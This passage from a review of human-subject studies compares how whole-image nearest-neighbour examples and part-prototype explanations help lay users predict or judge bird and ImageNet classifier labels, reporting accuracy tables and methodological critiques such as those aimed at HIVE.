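Someone clicking at random among the four answers would choose one of any given two half the time, so even the best result for similarity, 43%, is below chance, and people were actively rejecting the matches. They may also have been strict, because they accepted only 30.56% of the pairs from ACE, a method that groups image segments by similarity without classifying anything. A clear prototype also doesn't guarantee a clear match. Nearly 90% of ProtoTree's prototypes marked a sensible part, but people saw a resemblance in only 35% of its matches.

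### Why people can still predict the model's label

A user can guess 96% of ProtoPNet's labels while seeing little resemblance in its matches because the guessing task doesn't require judging resemblance. The screen listed the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with its match, its class number and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the best match. The instructions told participants that the model chooses by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If six of the ten belonged to class 112, three to class 45 and one to class 8, a user could answer "112" without looking at the birds.

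Davoodi and colleagues also kept only photographs for which the ten highest-scoring prototypes alone reproduced the model's label. The screen therefore always showed enough information to work out the label, which isn't true of ProtoPNet's explanations in general. With ProtoPool, each prototype had three class numbers, so the count was much harder to read and people guessed fewer than half of the labels correctly.

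The 96% and 40% results show that people can follow ProtoPNet's addition but often can't see why the numbers being added are high. When a head prototype matches a foot, the match still adds to the score for the prototype's species, and the user can still do the sum. People don't judge whether the classifier's label is right in the guessing task, so someone who predicts every label correctly may be unable to spot any of the classifier's errors.

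A model can label a photograph correctly even if its prototypes don't look like the regions they match, because the right class's prototypes only need to be closer than the others. On the seven ImageNet classes, Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype per class that was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

### What Davoodi and colleagues object to in *HIVE*

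Davoodi and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to *HIVE*, which they criticise for covering only two part-prototype models and one dataset. They also object to its graded rating scale, because people interpret such scales differently, whereas a choice between two images gives them a common reference. They add that *HIVE* assumed each prototype made sense on its own, and that it drew the models' usual rectangles, which can enclose a bird even when the heat map highlights the background.

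Their most important objection is that *HIVE* sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores, whereas the model adds up scores from all classes. This and the difference in task probably explain much of the gap between 54.5% and 96%. Kim and colleagues' participants had to judge by eye which of four sets of matches looked best, while Davoodi and colleagues' participants could see the class numbers and scores. But showing the scores also lets users ignore the pictures, so Davoodi and colleagues' design can't test whether the pictures help.

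Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* relied on class labels although its participants had no known expertise in 200 bird species. This criticism seems mistaken, because Kim and colleagues had hidden the labels to avoid relying on such expertise.

### Whole cases compared with heat maps

Studies of whole training examples mostly use the accept-or-reject task. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay users on ImageNet pictures and on Stanford Dogs, which contains photographs of 120 breeds. Each user saw the network's label and confidence, with either one type of explanation or none. Users who were given examples saw three post-hoc neighbours.

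A third of the test pictures were correctly labelled, a third were ordinary pictures that the network had mislabelled, and a third were adversarial, with small pixel changes that fooled the network. These are the average scores on the whole mixture:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |
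| GradCAM heat map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.85% | 56.67% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's score for its label. On ImageNet, users shown neighbours did better than users shown either kind of heat map, though only the advantage over GradCAM was statistically significant. On dog images, users shown neighbours did significantly worse than users shown no explanation.

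About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group scored lower than that on dogs, so the main problem was that people accepted too many labels.

The difference between the datasets depends on what people already know. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, and users could see the mistake. When it confused two dog breeds, the neighbours often came from a breed almost identical to the right one, and lay users could not tell the two breeds apart. The adversarial pictures caused most of the harm. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, neighbours gave the best score, 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for a simple rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence.

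Before each question, all users, including those given "nothing more", saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training pictures of it. The study therefore measures how much the *nearest* examples help beyond random ones, and the gain over no examples at all could be larger.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours scored 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM heat maps scored 68.00%. With so few people, the result only suggests that the advantage of neighbours isn't limited to beginners.

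### Whole cases that take part in the decision

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested neighbours that the classifier uses to make its decision, with 709 users and about 60 for each explanation on each dataset. Half of the labels were wrong. The users judged images of birds from CUB and everyday things from ImageNet-ReaL, a version of ImageNet with corrected labels.

CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr re-rank neighbours by comparing patches, and their displays mark the matching patches on each photograph. Two further groups of participants saw the examples from these classifiers without the marks.

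| Classifier and display | ImageNet-ReaL | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| kNN, up to five photographs | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr, marked patches | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| EMD-Corr, no marks | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr, marked patches | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| CHM-Corr, no marks | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On everyday objects, users without any explanation did best. This seems to contradict the 2021 result, but the classifiers in the 2022 study mislabelled different pictures, so each group saw different errors. The ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to notice than the kNN classifier's.

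The fairest comparison is between displays of the same classifier with and without marked patches. On birds, the marks raised people's accuracy by a statistically significant 4.0 points for CHM-Corr and 3.5 points for EMD-Corr. On everyday objects, they made no significant difference, perhaps because people already know which parts of a familiar object to compare.

CHM-Corr's marked patches helped people mainly by making them more suspicious. On CUB, users who saw the patches rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for users without an explanation and 33.22% for users who saw kNN examples. The kNN users' average accuracy was 64.75%, so they must have accepted about 96% of the correct labels.

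In one example, the kNN classifier and CHM-Corr both mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN examples accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the kNN photographs are more convincing because the classifier selects them for overall resemblance to the input, whether or not the label is right. They measured less variety among the photographs in the kNN displays. They also suspect that marks on the background made users doubt CHM-Corr's labels.

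Users who saw CHM-Corr's marks were also more suspicious of correct labels, accepting 85.99% of them, compared with 89.87% for users without an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate a team would be if the classifier decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest. On CUB, a team with CHM-Corr reached 86.25%, compared with 85.48% for CHM-Corr alone. But the ResNet-50 alone reached 87.38%, and adding people barely improved that.

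### Showing several probable classes

If photographs of one species make a wrong label look right, showing other species that the bird could be confused with might help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *PCNN* (2023) by asking users to accept or reject the labels that their classifier, C × S, gave to CUB photographs. Half of the labels were correct. 33 users saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species.

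Average accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. Users rejected 49.31% of wrong labels, up from 22.28%, but accepted 79.78% of correct labels, down from 90.99%. A user who sees a Caspian tern next to four other terns notices how little they differ, and so doubts correct labels too.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. C × S labels 88.59% of CUB photographs correctly, so 1,000 photographs would produce about 886 correct labels and 114 wrong ones. If users behaved as they did in the experiment, the results would be:

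| Per 1,000 photographs | Neighbours from one species | Neighbours from five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught | 25 | 56 |
| Correct labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Right judgements overall | 832 | 763 |

The five-species display would catch 31 more errors than the one-species display, but it would also lead users to reject 99 more correct labels. A user who accepted every label would make 886 right judgements, more than either group. By this calculation, the five-species display gives more right judgements than the one-species display only if more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. With a more accurate classifier, it is better only if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label, which could well be true of a medical scan. People may also accept labels more readily when errors are rare, so the real figures could differ.

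The 60 users all came from the researchers' own institution, and the two groups were small. Still, the 27-point drop in misplaced trust is large, and both groups judged labels from the same classifier, unlike the groups in the main comparisons of the 2022 study.

### When neighbours change what people see

Examples can affect how users judge the picture itself as well as the label. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether a classifier would label a picture as baseball. They worked through three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four pictures, from either class, that were closest to the input in a two-dimensional map of the classifier's features.

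The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so a participant who assumed it was always right would score 14. In the last block, people shown neighbours predicted 14.3 of its answers correctly on average, and people not shown them predicted 12.8. The neighbours helped, but people who saw them did only about as well as if they had assumed the classifier was always right.

People also classified each picture themselves. Those not shown neighbours were right about 98% of the time throughout. Those shown neighbours were right 98.9% of the time in the first block, before they saw any, and 92.4% and 93.4% of the time afterwards. For one picture, 99% of the people without neighbours gave the right class, compared with 56% of those with them. Glasgow and colleagues chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect is probably smaller with ordinary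 pictures. But the task was easy, and lay users judging sparrows have much weaker impressions of their own to weigh against similar photographs.

### Long displays

Several researchers concluded from small preliminary tests that long displays overwhelm lay users. Kim and colleagues found this with ProtoTree's full tree, and in 2022 Nguyen and colleagues said the same of whole trees and of displays with more than ten prototypes. For this reason, most of the studies show five examples or fewer, and *HIVE* simplified both of its part-prototype models.

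None of these tests measured how accuracy changes with the length of the display. The nearest measurement is session time in *HIVE*, which averaged 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet, 10.4 minutes for ProtoTree and about seven minutes for each kind of heat map. Participants who saw ProtoPNet also rated each match, which took some of that time. Since people saw simplified displays, the results can't show how they would cope with the explanations that the models actually produce.

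### The closest studies to a direct comparison

None of these studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, gave the same users both whole training examples and part-prototypes. A few came close by varying how the examples were marked or chosen.

Kenny and colleagues showed 163 people wrongly labelled ImageNet pictures, each beside its post-hoc neighbour. Each person rated how correct 24 of these labels were on a scale from 1 to 5, so there is no chance level. Half of the pairs had one important region highlighted in each picture, and participants were split into two groups that saw opposite halves highlighted.

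Highlighting did not improve people's overall ability to reject wrong labels. The clearest effect came from a later analysis of ambiguous cases, such as a pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of pictures, the average rating for these cases was 3.04 with highlighting and 2.83 without. The reported p-value of 0.036 is from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Kenny and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as better calibration, because the label "lemon" is partly right. The evidence for this is weak, and a display that makes wrong labels look more correct could do harm in other cases.

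Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed people whole training images and used parts only to choose them. The 98 participants judged 36 labels that a classifier had given to handwritten digits in Kannada, a South Indian script that the researchers expected them not to know. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw the three training digits of the predicted class that were closest to the input. The other group saw three training digits from that class that were closest to its typical image in the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

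Users rated wrong labels as less correct when they saw the typical examples (2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83), while their ratings of correct labels hardly changed (4.33 and 4.35). They judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. Unlike the five-species display in *PCNN*, the typical examples did not make users noticeably worse at judging correct labels.

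When a classifier predicts the wrong class, the nearest examples from that class are the ones that look most like the input, which probably hides the mistake. Typical examples look less like the input, so they probably make the mistake easier to see. However, a typical example is harder to define for photographs of sparrows, which differ in pose, age and sex, than for Kannada digits, which are clean, centred images with little variation.

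Users' opinions are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. Ford and Keane found no significant difference between their groups in trust, satisfaction or perceived helpfulness, although one group made better judgements. *HIVE*'s participants said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes, yet they believed most of the wrong labels. In *XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), 51 people compared several explanations for a classifier of three-dimensional objects and chose the prototype-based one as the best 48.4% of the time. This preference doesn't show whether the prototypes would help anyone notice an error.

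The two kinds of evidence can't be compared across studies, even when the task is to accept or reject labels for the same birds. The useful measure is how much more often people accept a correct label than a wrong one. This difference was 19.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet in *HIVE*, about 29.5 for kNN examples in the 2022 study and 13.3 for neighbours from one species in *PCNN*. The two results for whole photographs differ more from each other than either does from the part-prototype result. The studies had different classifiers, participants and instructions. *HIVE* also hid the species names, while the 2022 study gave the name and six sample photographs of the species before each question.
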